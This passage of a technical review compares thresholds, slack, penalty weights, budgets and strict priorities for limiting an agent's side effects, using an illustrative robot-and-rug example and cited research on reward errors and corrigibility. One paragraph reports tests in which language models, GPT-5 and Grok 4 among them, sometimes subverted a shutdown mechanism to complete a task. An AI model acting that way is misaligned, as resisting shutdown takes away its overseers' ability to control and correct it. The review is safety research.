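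SFELLA did better than the threshold method during learning in three of the four environments. After learning, it scored an average of 4.36 in Sokoban while the threshold method scored 40, so the abstract's claim that the two performed the same after learning is not true there. Nineteen runs scoring 40 and 81 scoring −4 would produce SFELLA's average.

The last column matters for the choice between weights and thresholds. With a weight of 1, the agent pushed the box into the corner and left doors open. With a weight of 100, its final scores were almost identical to those with the threshold, and its scores during learning were slightly higher in Doors, Sokoban and Unbreakable Bottles and much higher in Breakable Bottles. The threshold was tuned for these environments, while the weight of 1 was a default. These results give no reason to prefer a threshold to a well-chosen weight, but they do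 show that the weight has to be chosen carefully.

### What rescaling does to a threshold

Smith and colleagues expected a threshold to fail when the scale of the rewards changed. They multiplied each reward in turn by 0.01, 0.1, 10 and 100 without adjusting the threshold.

Rescaling the task reward hardly affected the thresholded agent's final scores in any environment, as one would expect from an impact budget. Shrinking the impact reward to a tenth of its original size lowered the final score from 36 to 27.6 in Breakable Bottles, from 43 to 25 in Doors and from 40 to −4 in Sokoban, because every side effect became small enough to pass the threshold. Enlarging the impact reward made the agent stricter than necessary, which reduced its score only in Unbreakable Bottles, from 43.6 to 37.8 at 100 times the original size.

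SFELLA handled a smaller impact reward somewhat better. When the reward was a tenth of its original size, SFELLA still found the best solution in Doors, but not in Breakable Bottles or Sokoban. At a hundredth, it failed in all three. Smith and colleagues describe the support for their hypothesis as mixed.

Because of this formula, SFELLA also depends on scale. When applied to the whole plans in the rug example, it selects doing nothing, because even the detour's impact of 2 contributes −6.4, while its 85 points contribute only 4.5. Dividing all impacts by 10 makes it select the detour, and dividing them by 100 makes it select the straight route over the rug. The scale of the task reward matters much less. Multiplying large task values by 10 adds about 2.3 to the logarithm of each, which leaves their differences almost unchanged.

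### Agents that stop acting

In Breakable Bottles, a threshold can keep an agent from finishing its task. While exploring, the agent may pick up a second bottle. It has no action for putting one down, so every way to finish the delivery now carries a risk of dropping one. If that risk exceeds the threshold and impact has priority, the agent's best option is to stand still, even though it loses a point at each step.

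In some repetitions, the thresholded agent's task score stopped improving at around episode 2,000 and caught up with SFELLA's only at around episode 4,000. Smith and colleagues attribute the recovery to the agent exploring less and so no longer getting into such states. But the trained policy still has no good response to them, so the robot might stop again if somebody handed it a second bottle.

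To test whether smoothness explains SFELLA's faster learning, Smith and colleagues rounded the values before transforming them. When they rounded impact to the nearest hundredth, the average score during learning in Breakable Bottles was 6.6. Rounding to the nearest whole unit gave 4.1, and rounding to the nearest hundred gave 1.4, slightly below the 1.8 scored with the threshold.

They take this to confirm that smoothness helps, but the coarsest rounding also reduces an impact of 1 to zero, so the agent ignores side effects altogether. It scored 1.4, close to the 1.5 of the agent with a weight of 1, which also did too little to avoid breaking bottles. In Unbreakable Bottles, where side effects are easy to reverse, the same rounding slightly raised the score.

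### Goals at the end of a route

Tercan and Prabhu show that Q-learning with a threshold can fail even when all the task reward comes at the end, so that there is no earlier reward to remember. This can happen when the task is to reach a goal and the second objective is to avoid bad tiles on the way.

Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and γ is 0.95. The robot can reach the goal in two moves by crossing a bad tile, or in four by going around the tile. At the start, heading straight for the goal has a value of 95, because the reward comes on the second move and is discounted once. Starting the detour has a value of about 85.7, since that reward is discounted three times.

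With a threshold of 100, neither move qualifies, so the robot takes the one with the higher value and crosses the bad tile. A threshold of 85 permits the detour, but it also permits bumping into a wall and staying in place, which has a value of about 90.3 because the robot can still reach the goal afterwards. Bumping into the wall also avoids the bad tile, so the second objective does not favor the detour. The robot may keep bumping into the wall and never reach the goal.

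The same thing happens without discounting. A slack in each state can also cause it, as with the robot that waits for ever under Wray and colleagues' limit on each step. The problem disappears if the second objective gives the agent an incentive to finish, for example by deducting points for time taken.

Tercan and Prabhu adjust the policy directly instead of learning these values. Their method calculates a gradient for each objective, which is the change to the policy's parameters that would improve that objective fastest. It trains the policy on the first objective until the policy reaches the threshold. It then trains on the second objective, but only in directions that should not undo progress on the first.

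The new direction must make an angle of at most 90° − Δ with the first objective's gradient. With Δ at zero, the method would allow a step at right angles to that gradient, which leaves the first objective unchanged only if the step is infinitely small. A positive Δ adds a safety margin for finite steps. If no direction satisfies the condition, the method stops. A less cautious version allows the first objective to fall as long as it stays above the threshold.

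The researchers counted a run as successful if the final policy succeeded in at least 90 of 100 episodes. Seven of ten random seeds met this standard in a maze where the agent's first objective was to limit its penalties from bad tiles, and four of ten did in a maze where the first objective was to reach the goal. The method can therefore learn policies that thresholded Q-learning cannot, but it does not do so reliably. On a third problem, which had six objectives, it succeeded only with a suitable positive Δ.

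Qiu, Wang and colleagues, in *LPPG-RL*, also project policy gradients to respect priorities among subtasks, and combine this with exploration of the subproblems.

### Learning a strict order

Theoretical results are more favourable when the agent only has to learn to follow a strict order of priority among its objectives. Skalse and colleagues proved that a form of Q-learning converges to the best policy under such an order. The agent learns separate values for each objective. When it updates the values for the second objective, it considers only actions that are nearly the best for the first.

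Learned values contain errors, so two actions that truly tie will almost never have identical estimates, and a learner that required exact ties would ignore the second objective. The agent therefore treats actions as tied if their estimated values are within a tolerance τ of the best action's value, rather than above an absolute threshold.

The convergence theorem requires finite sets of states and actions, bounded rewards, suitable learning rates and repeated trials of every action in every state. It also requires either discounting or certainty that every policy eventually reaches an end state. The most demanding condition is that the tolerance τ must be smaller than every difference between the true values of two actions in the same state. If two actions are worth 100 and 99.9, a tolerance of 0.5 would wrongly treat them as tied. Read literally, the condition rules out exact ties, but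 a strict order uses the second objective only when there is an exact tie, so the condition presumably refers to differences other than zero. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the designer generally can't know the smallest difference in advance.

They therefore add a bound that holds for any tolerance τ. Once learning has settled, the agent loses at most τ/(1 − γ) on the first objective compared with the strict optimum. Wray and colleagues' per-step limit relates to their slack in the same way, so a large tolerance works like a slack. The bound also applies to the second objective, but not to any further ones.

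A second group of algorithms adjusts the policy directly. They learn later objectives more slowly and use Lagrange multipliers to keep earlier objectives close to the levels already reached. They have the same convergence guarantees as the underlying learning method, which often guarantees convergence only to a local optimum.

Skalse and colleagues tested agents that put safety before reward against three methods for constrained reinforcement learning. In a large grid with unsafe squares, a random push moved the agent one time in ten. The value-based agent was the safest but earned no reward, as expected when safety has strict priority and every move carries some risk. The policy-based agents earned the most reward and were about as safe as most of the constrained methods.

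In a simulated traffic intersection, every method caused about as many collisions as an agent acting at random but learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, because the agent improves on the second objective when the first is too hard. However, a designer who put safety first would get a car that is better at crossing the intersection but no safer. Skalse and colleagues also promise safety only for the final policy, not during learning.

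### Errors near a threshold

Learned values are noisy, and a threshold can magnify small errors. If an agent using a penalty weight misjudges one plan's score by 1 point, the plan it chooses will be at most 1 point worse than the best plan by that score. But suppose the agent in the rug example uses a task threshold of 85 and estimates the detour at 84 instead of 85. It then rejects the detour and cuts the corner, which raises its impact from 2 to 8.

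Vamplew and colleagues identified this interaction between noise and thresholds in their 2021 experiments and considered it relevant to multi-objective learning in general. In *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, Ding and colleagues (2025) also found that noisy estimates can prevent value-based methods from converging to the best policy when outcomes are random.

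Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, examine two related faults, one of which is sensitivity to overestimation. Q-learning builds its values from the highest of several noisy estimates, which tends to be too high, so a plan that falls short of a task threshold may appear to meet it.

The other fault is interference between values. Suppose impact is the first priority, with a threshold of 8, and the agent later chooses between two actions with the same task value and impacts of 0 and 8. Both pass the threshold, so the agent takes each half the time and learns an average impact of 4 for that state. An earlier action with an impact of 4 then seems to lead to an acceptable total of 8, but in half the runs the actual total is 12.

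### Rewards after deployment

Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent with an augmented state still needs a reward signal after training, because part of its state is the reward it has earned so far. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent can run without one, since its policy depends only on the environment's state.

In a video game, the signal is still available after training. A physical robot may have trained in a laboratory with thermal cameras, motion-capture sensors and accelerometers that its users do not have. Even if they install these sensors, the robot could not follow its policy if one failed, even though its other sensors still worked. An agent with a threshold on accumulated impact would likewise have to keep measuring impact, unless the measure depends only on states the agent can observe, as the potential-based measure does.

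Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict rewards from the states and actions that the robot can observe. Because true rewards are available during training, this is easier than inferring a reward from human preferences. But the robot can't simply switch to predictions after deployment. In their example, an action earns 4 points on one objective, chosen at random, and none on the other. The model predicts the average, 2 points on each, so the robot can no longer tell which objective it has to catch up on.

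If the robot keeps its old policy when it can't observe its rewards, its average score falls from 4 to 2. Another policy earns 3 points on both objectives every time, for a score of 3, so it beats the old policy only when the robot can't observe its rewards. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend training the policy on predicted rewards from the start if the true rewards will be missing later.

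## What each rule does when the task reward is wrong

Besides leaving things out of the task reward, a designer can put something wrong into it. Suppose the box-pushing robot earns a bonus for arriving very early, and nobody noticed that it can do so by knocking a hole through a wall. No other route is fast enough to earn the bonus. The rug example then has a fifth plan, again with illustrative figures:

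| Plan | Task value V, as the reward scores it | Impact D |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 130 | 50 |
| Straight over the rug | 100 | 10 |
| Corner of the rug | 94 | 8 |
| Detour | 85 | 2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The designer would have given Wall a very low score if anyone had thought of it.

### One overrated plan

With a slack of 15, the robot must now knock through the wall. Wall raises V\* from 100 to 130, so a plan needs at least 115 points to qualify, and only Wall has that many. With a penalty weight of 1, Straight scores 90 and Wall scores 80, so the robot drives over the rug. It also drives over the rug with an impact budget of 10, which rules Wall out.

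The slack planners were not designed for a wrong task reward. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* assumes that the task model is correct and that side effects are not prohibitive.

The penalty weight protects the wall only if the error in the reward is small enough. If the robot has to commit to one plan, the three rules respond to a growing error as follows:

| Wall's score | Slack of 15 | Weight of 2 | Budget of 10 |
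|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Detour | Detour | Straight |
| 105 | Corner | Detour | Straight |
| 112 | Straight | Detour | Straight |
| 130 | Wall | Detour | Straight |
| 200 | Wall | Wall | Straight |

With the slack, the robot's impact rises from 2 to 8 and then to 10 before it touches the wall, because each increase in V\* rules out another lower-impact plan. With a weight of 2, the robot takes the detour until Wall's score passes 181, and with a weight of 10 it would do so until the score passes 565. Any positive weight fails if the score is high enough, as with the plan that wrecked the room.

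The budget rules out plans based only on their impact, so no error in the reward can make the robot choose a plan with an impact above 10. The robot may still do something useless. If the reward mistakenly gave 150 points for spinning the box on the spot, which has an impact of 5, the robot would spin the box under all three rules.

This protection requires the budget to apply to each run, because a cap on average impact still allows rare disasters. Once Wall's score exceeds 175, the best policy with an average impact of at most 10 knocks through the wall in one run out of six.

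### A plan that changes the choice without being chosen

An overrated plan can cause damage under a slack even if the robot never carries it out. Suppose the slack is 35. Without Wall, a plan needs 65 points, and the robot takes the detour. Adding Wall raises the requirement to 95 points. Only Wall and Straight reach that, and Straight has less impact, so the robot drives over the rug.

This violates a principle that economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If someone prefers the detour to the straight route, discovering a third route they don't want should not reverse that preference. A penalty weight always satisfies the principle, because each plan's score depends only on its own task value and impact. A budget also satisfies it when the robot has to commit to a single plan. Under either rule, adding Wall makes the robot choose Wall or changes nothing.

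The slack rule still has this problem when the robot can randomise. At a slack of 35 without Wall, the robot can take the detour in about 76% of runs and do nothing in the others, for an average impact of 1.5. With Wall on the list, it has to average 95 points, so it goes straight in two thirds of runs and takes the detour in the rest, which raises the average impact to 7.3.

Small random errors can have the same effect as one large mistake, because V\* is the highest score on the list. Suppose a robot compares 1,000 plans that are all truly worth 100 points, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. The highest estimate will be about 116 on average. A slack of 15 then sets the limit at 101, which is above the true value of every plan, so the errors have used up all the slack. A robot that considers more plans will overestimate V\* by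 more.

### A fixed target

The designer can remove V\* from the rule by setting a fixed target, such as V ≥ 80, like the learning agents' task thresholds. The robot then takes the detour whether the reward gives Wall 130 points or a million, and adding Wall to the list of plans can't change its choice among the others.

But a target that is too high can force the robot to use the faulty plan. Suppose a heavier box makes the three ordinary routes worth 25 points less, while Wall still earns its bonus. Straight is now worth 75 points, so only Wall reaches the target of 80, and the robot knocks through the wall. With a target of 50, it would have taken the detour, which is now worth 60.

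A cap on the task value works in a similar way. If every score above 100 counts as 100, Wall is worth no more than Straight and has five times the impact. No positive penalty weight then selects Wall, and a slack of 15 selects the detour again. The cap has to be close to what a plan can score without exploiting the reward error. With a cap of 120, the slack rule requires 105 points, and the robot still knocks through the wall.

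### Agents that aim for a range

SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig, designs agents that don't maximise an objective. Its researchers consider maximising unsafe when the objective doesn't perfectly match what people want. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) give the agent an aspiration, a set of acceptable values for the expected totals of one or more measured quantities. One of their examples is to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each.

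An aspiration for a single quantity is a range. If the target is at least 80 points, the range runs from 80 to the highest value the agent could reach. Dima and colleagues compare such a target to satisficing, or settling for a result that is good enough. The designer can also set an upper limit, as in a range of 80 to 90 points.

An upper end to the target range does not by itself protect the wall, because the range applies to the average. A robot that knocks through the wall in 65% of runs and does nothing in the rest averages 85 points, which is within a range of 80 to 90. The designer can add an impact budget by also requiring an average impact of at most 3. Any policy that meets both conditions knocks through the wall in at most about 2.4% of runs, and the budget provides most of that protection.

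The agent meets its aspiration step by step. In each state, it first picks a candidate action freely. If that action would make the expected total too high or too low, the agent randomizes between it and actions that correct the total, keeping the candidate's probability as high as possible. For example, a robot that aims for exactly 85 points and picks the straight route can go straight 85% of the time and do nothing otherwise.

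Safety criteria can guide the free choice. Dima and colleagues suggest several, such as how far an action departs from a default policy and how unpredictable the agent could make the world afterwards. They advise against simply minimising such a criterion, because optimising an imperfect measure can have unintended consequences. Instead, the agent picks actions at random, with worse-scoring actions less likely. With impact as the only criterion, an action's probability is proportional to e^(−βD), where β controls how strongly the agent avoids impact.

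Applied to the four plans worth at least 80 points, this formula gives the following probabilities:

| β | Detour | Corner | Straight | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 27% | 22% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 99.7% | 0.2% | Below 0.1% | Practically 0 |

Dima and colleagues argue that choosing at random among adequate actions is a safety measure, because a random action is very unlikely to be harmful in some special way. This argument depends on harmful actions being rare among the adequate ones. Here one adequate plan in four is harmful, so an agent choosing purely at random would knock through the wall in a quarter of runs.

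After each action, the agent has to decide what to aim for in the state it reaches. Suppose an action leads to one of two rooms with equal probability. The agent can earn anything from 0 to 100 points in the first room and from 60 to 100 in the second, so the action can be worth 30 to 100 points on average. An aspiration of 85 lies 79% of the way up that range. The agent therefore aims equally far up the range in each room, for about 79 points in the first and 91 in the second, which keeps the average at 85.

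An overrated plan can distort this step. If the second room contains a plan that the reward wrongly scores at 140, the range there becomes 60 to 140, and the action's range becomes 30 to 120. The aspiration of 85 is now 61% of the way up the action's range, so the agent aims for 61 in the first room and 109 in the second. No correctly scored plan in the second room earns more than 100, so the agent can average 109 only by using the overrated plan in at least 22% of visits. This happens even though the designer set a modest aspiration of 85 and never changed it, because the method divides the aspiration between the rooms according to the highest score available in each. Once the agent has committed to the higher aim, safety criteria can't prevent it from using the overrated plan.

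The method guarantees that the expected totals fall within the aspiration if some policy can achieve that. It requires a known model with finitely many states, none of which the agent can visit twice. Preparation time grows linearly with the number of possible transitions, so the method is practical for fairly large models.

### Which limit lets the wall in later

When the designer doesn't know how much impact a task needs, it is natural to start with a strict setting and loosen it until the robot is useful. Turner prefers a penalty to a cap here because catastrophic plans tend to appear later in this process under a penalty. A penalized agent takes the plans with the best return per unit of impact first, and chooses a plan with more impact only if the extra reward outweighs the extra penalty. Under a cap, the agent will choose a plan with enormous impact if it fits within the limit and scores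 even slightly higher than the others.

The rug example supports this only in part. To compare the two rules, let the allowance be b under a budget and 1/λ under a penalty, so that a larger number means a looser limit in both cases. With Wall at 130 points, each plan first appears at these values:

| Plan | Budget b | Penalty 1/λ |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | 2 | 0.024 |
| Corner | 8 | Never |
| Straight | 10 | 0.53 |
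| Wall | 50 | 1.33 |

A penalty leaves more room for error if the designer is content with the detour. The allowance grows about 57-fold under a penalty between the first appearance of the detour and that of Wall, compared with 25-fold under a budget. If the designer is satisfied only with the straight route, a budget gives the wider margin, because the allowance grows 5-fold between Straight and Wall, compared with 2.5-fold under a penalty.

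The comparison also depends on how badly the reward overrates Wall. The budget's margins depend only on impact, so they stay the same, while the penalty's margins shrink as Wall's score rises:

| Wall's score | Detour to Wall, budget | Detour to Wall, penalty | Straight to Wall, budget | Straight to Wall, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 25-fold | 1,700-fold | 5-fold | 75-fold |
| 115 | 25-fold | 113-fold | 5-fold | 5-fold |
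| 130 | 25-fold | 57-fold | 5-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 168 | 25-fold | 25-fold | 5-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 200 | 25-fold | 18-fold | 5-fold | Straight never appears |

Turner's preference is justified when the reward favors a catastrophe only slightly. The case for a budget gets stronger as the error in the reward grows.

Turner avoids the worst cases by assuming that task values lie between 0 and 1. Suppose also that every catastrophe has an impact of at least C, that the best satisfactory plan is worth u and has an impact of at most I, and that any plan worth at least w is satisfactory. Doing nothing scores zero, and a catastrophe scores at most 1 − λC, so the agent prefers doing nothing to any catastrophe while 1/λ is below C. The best satisfactory plan scores at least u − λI, so the plan the agent chooses must have a task value of at least u − λI. Once 1/λ reaches I/(u − w), this lower bound is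 at least w, and the chosen plan is satisfactory.

If C is ten times I and u − w is 0.3, the agent chooses a satisfactory plan once 1/λ reaches 3.3I, and it cannot choose a catastrophe until 1/λ reaches 10I. This gives the designer a threefold margin without knowing how far the reward overrates any particular catastrophe. But the designer does need an upper limit on every score, including faulty ones, and a good estimate of how much more impact catastrophes have than useful plans.

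### Ranking safety above the task

A designer who doesn't trust the task reward can give it the lowest priority. The agent then uses the reward only to choose between equally safe plans, so an error in the reward can't make it choose a less safe one.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, use the example of a shutdown instruction to argue for a strict ranking. They cite tests in which GPT-5, Grok 4 and other language models sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to complete a task. A designer could give the agent a bonus for obeying, but it would have to exceed everything the agent could gain by disobeying. If each remaining task is worth 10 points, a bonus of 25 is enough when two tasks remain but not when three do. The bonus would have to grow with the number of tasks, which has no upper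 limit.

Benavoli and colleagues give obedience strict priority over the task, so no amount of task reward can outweigh any amount of obedience. They call such preferences non-Archimedean. They don't use an infinite bonus for obedience because, although it would always be large enough, infinity plus 1 is the same as infinity plus 2, and the agent could no longer tell a good plan from a poor one.

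Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks five objectives. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In descending order of priority, the agent should:

1. wait for a person's approval before acting;
2. keep its off-switch working;
3. tell the truth;
4. have little impact, according to a version of AUP for agents that can't observe everything;
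5. earn the task reward.

In the rug example, the robot would propose knocking through the wall and then wait, so a person could refuse. That protects the wall only if somebody is paying attention. Nayebi proves that an agent can be corrigible and still do more harm than good. The proof that people benefit overall assumes they switch the agent off whenever they expect its action to be worse than shutdown.

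The agent maximises a weighted sum with large gaps between the weights α₁ to α₅, although Nayebi calls the ranking lexicographic. The task reward lies between −B and B, so an action can gain at most 2Bα₅ from it. If c is the smallest penalty for an action with any impact, the weight on impact must satisfy α₄c > 2Bα₅. With B = 1 and c = 0.1, the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 meet all the theorem's conditions. An action with any impact then loses at least 2.1 from the impact penalty and gains at most 2 from the task reward.

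Such a ranking holds only if the task reward stays within its bound. If a faulty reward could reach 10 instead of 1, an action might gain as much as 11 from the task, and the agent would take the action despite the penalty of 2.1. As with any finite penalty, the designer has to clip the reward or raise the other weights.

The guarantee also weakens when the agent learns its objectives from data. Nayebi limits the probability of a violation in a single step to a constant times ε, where ε is the planning error plus four times the largest error in the weighted sum. For the weights above, the constant is about 11, so an ε of 0.005 limits that probability to 5.5%. But an error of 0.01 in the first objective alone adds 0.34 to the weighted sum, because its weight is 34. The limit is then about 1,500%, which guarantees nothing. Wider gaps between the weights improve the limit but magnify errors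 in the objectives with the largest weights.

For agents that act over many steps, the theorem's condition can hold only if the discount factor γ is below 0.1. Each safety margin must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the four safety weights plus Bα₅. The margin for low impact is always less than α₄, while the required gaps make M more than 4.5α₄, so 9γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1. A reward two steps away then counts for less than 1% of the same reward now, so the proof doesn't cover agents that plan ahead to any useful extent. Nayebi suggests enlarging the gaps when γ is close to 1, but this doesn't raise the limit, because M contains the same weights and grows with them.

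### When safety leaves no room for the task

A safety objective with strict priority can also stop the agent from doing anything, as in the rug example when low impact comes first. Under Nayebi's theorem, the agent's impact penalty will be zero, which is useful only if some productive action has no measured impact.

Benavoli and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Driving a car always carries some chance of killing somebody, so a robot that gives "do not kill" strict priority might refuse to drive out for coffee. They consider a shutdown instruction better suited to top priority because its meaning is clear and people can prepare for the consequences. For example, an aeroplane's autopilot can shut down safely if a qualified pilot is on board. They think strict priorities are much harder to apply to vaguer instructions with less certain outcomes, but still possible with suitable backup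 systems.

Strict priority for safety and a zero-risk constraint cause problems when the agent can't reduce the risk to zero without giving up the task. Shakerinava and colleagues compare the rules on a path-planning problem in which an unsafe region lies between the agent and its target. A penalty leads to a short path that clips the region, while strict priority and a zero-risk constraint both lead to a longer path around it. The only drawback of the safer path is the extra distance. If every path carried some risk, no path would satisfy the zero-risk constraint, and strict priority would select the path with the lowest risk even if it took a hundred times as long as one that was almost as safe. If the agent could stay at home instead, it would do so and give up the task, much as Skalse and colleagues' value-based agent earned no reward.

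The usual remedy is to let the agent treat small differences in safety as ties. If the robot is allowed up to 2 units more impact than the minimum, it takes the detour. Since doing nothing has an impact of zero, this slack on impact is the same as an impact budget of 2. It also avoids the problem that Wall caused for task slack, because the limit stays at 2 however highly the reward scores a new plan.

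A slack on safety and a budget differ when the lowest achievable risk is above zero. Suppose an ambulance has to reach a hospital, and its safest route has a crash risk of 3 in 100,000. A budget of 2 in 100,000 permits no route. A slack of 2 in 100,000 above the safest route permits any route with a risk of up to 5 in 100,000. On an icy night, when the safest route has a risk of 50 in 100,000, the same slack permits a risk of up to 52 in 100,000. The slack always leaves the ambulance a route, but it does not cap the total risk.

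A safety-first order also makes the agent depend more on its measure of safety. Suppose the impact measure records only changes to the floor and gives Wall an impact of 1 instead of 50. With up to 2 units of impact allowed, the robot can choose between Wall, the detour and doing nothing, and the faulty bonus makes it choose Wall.
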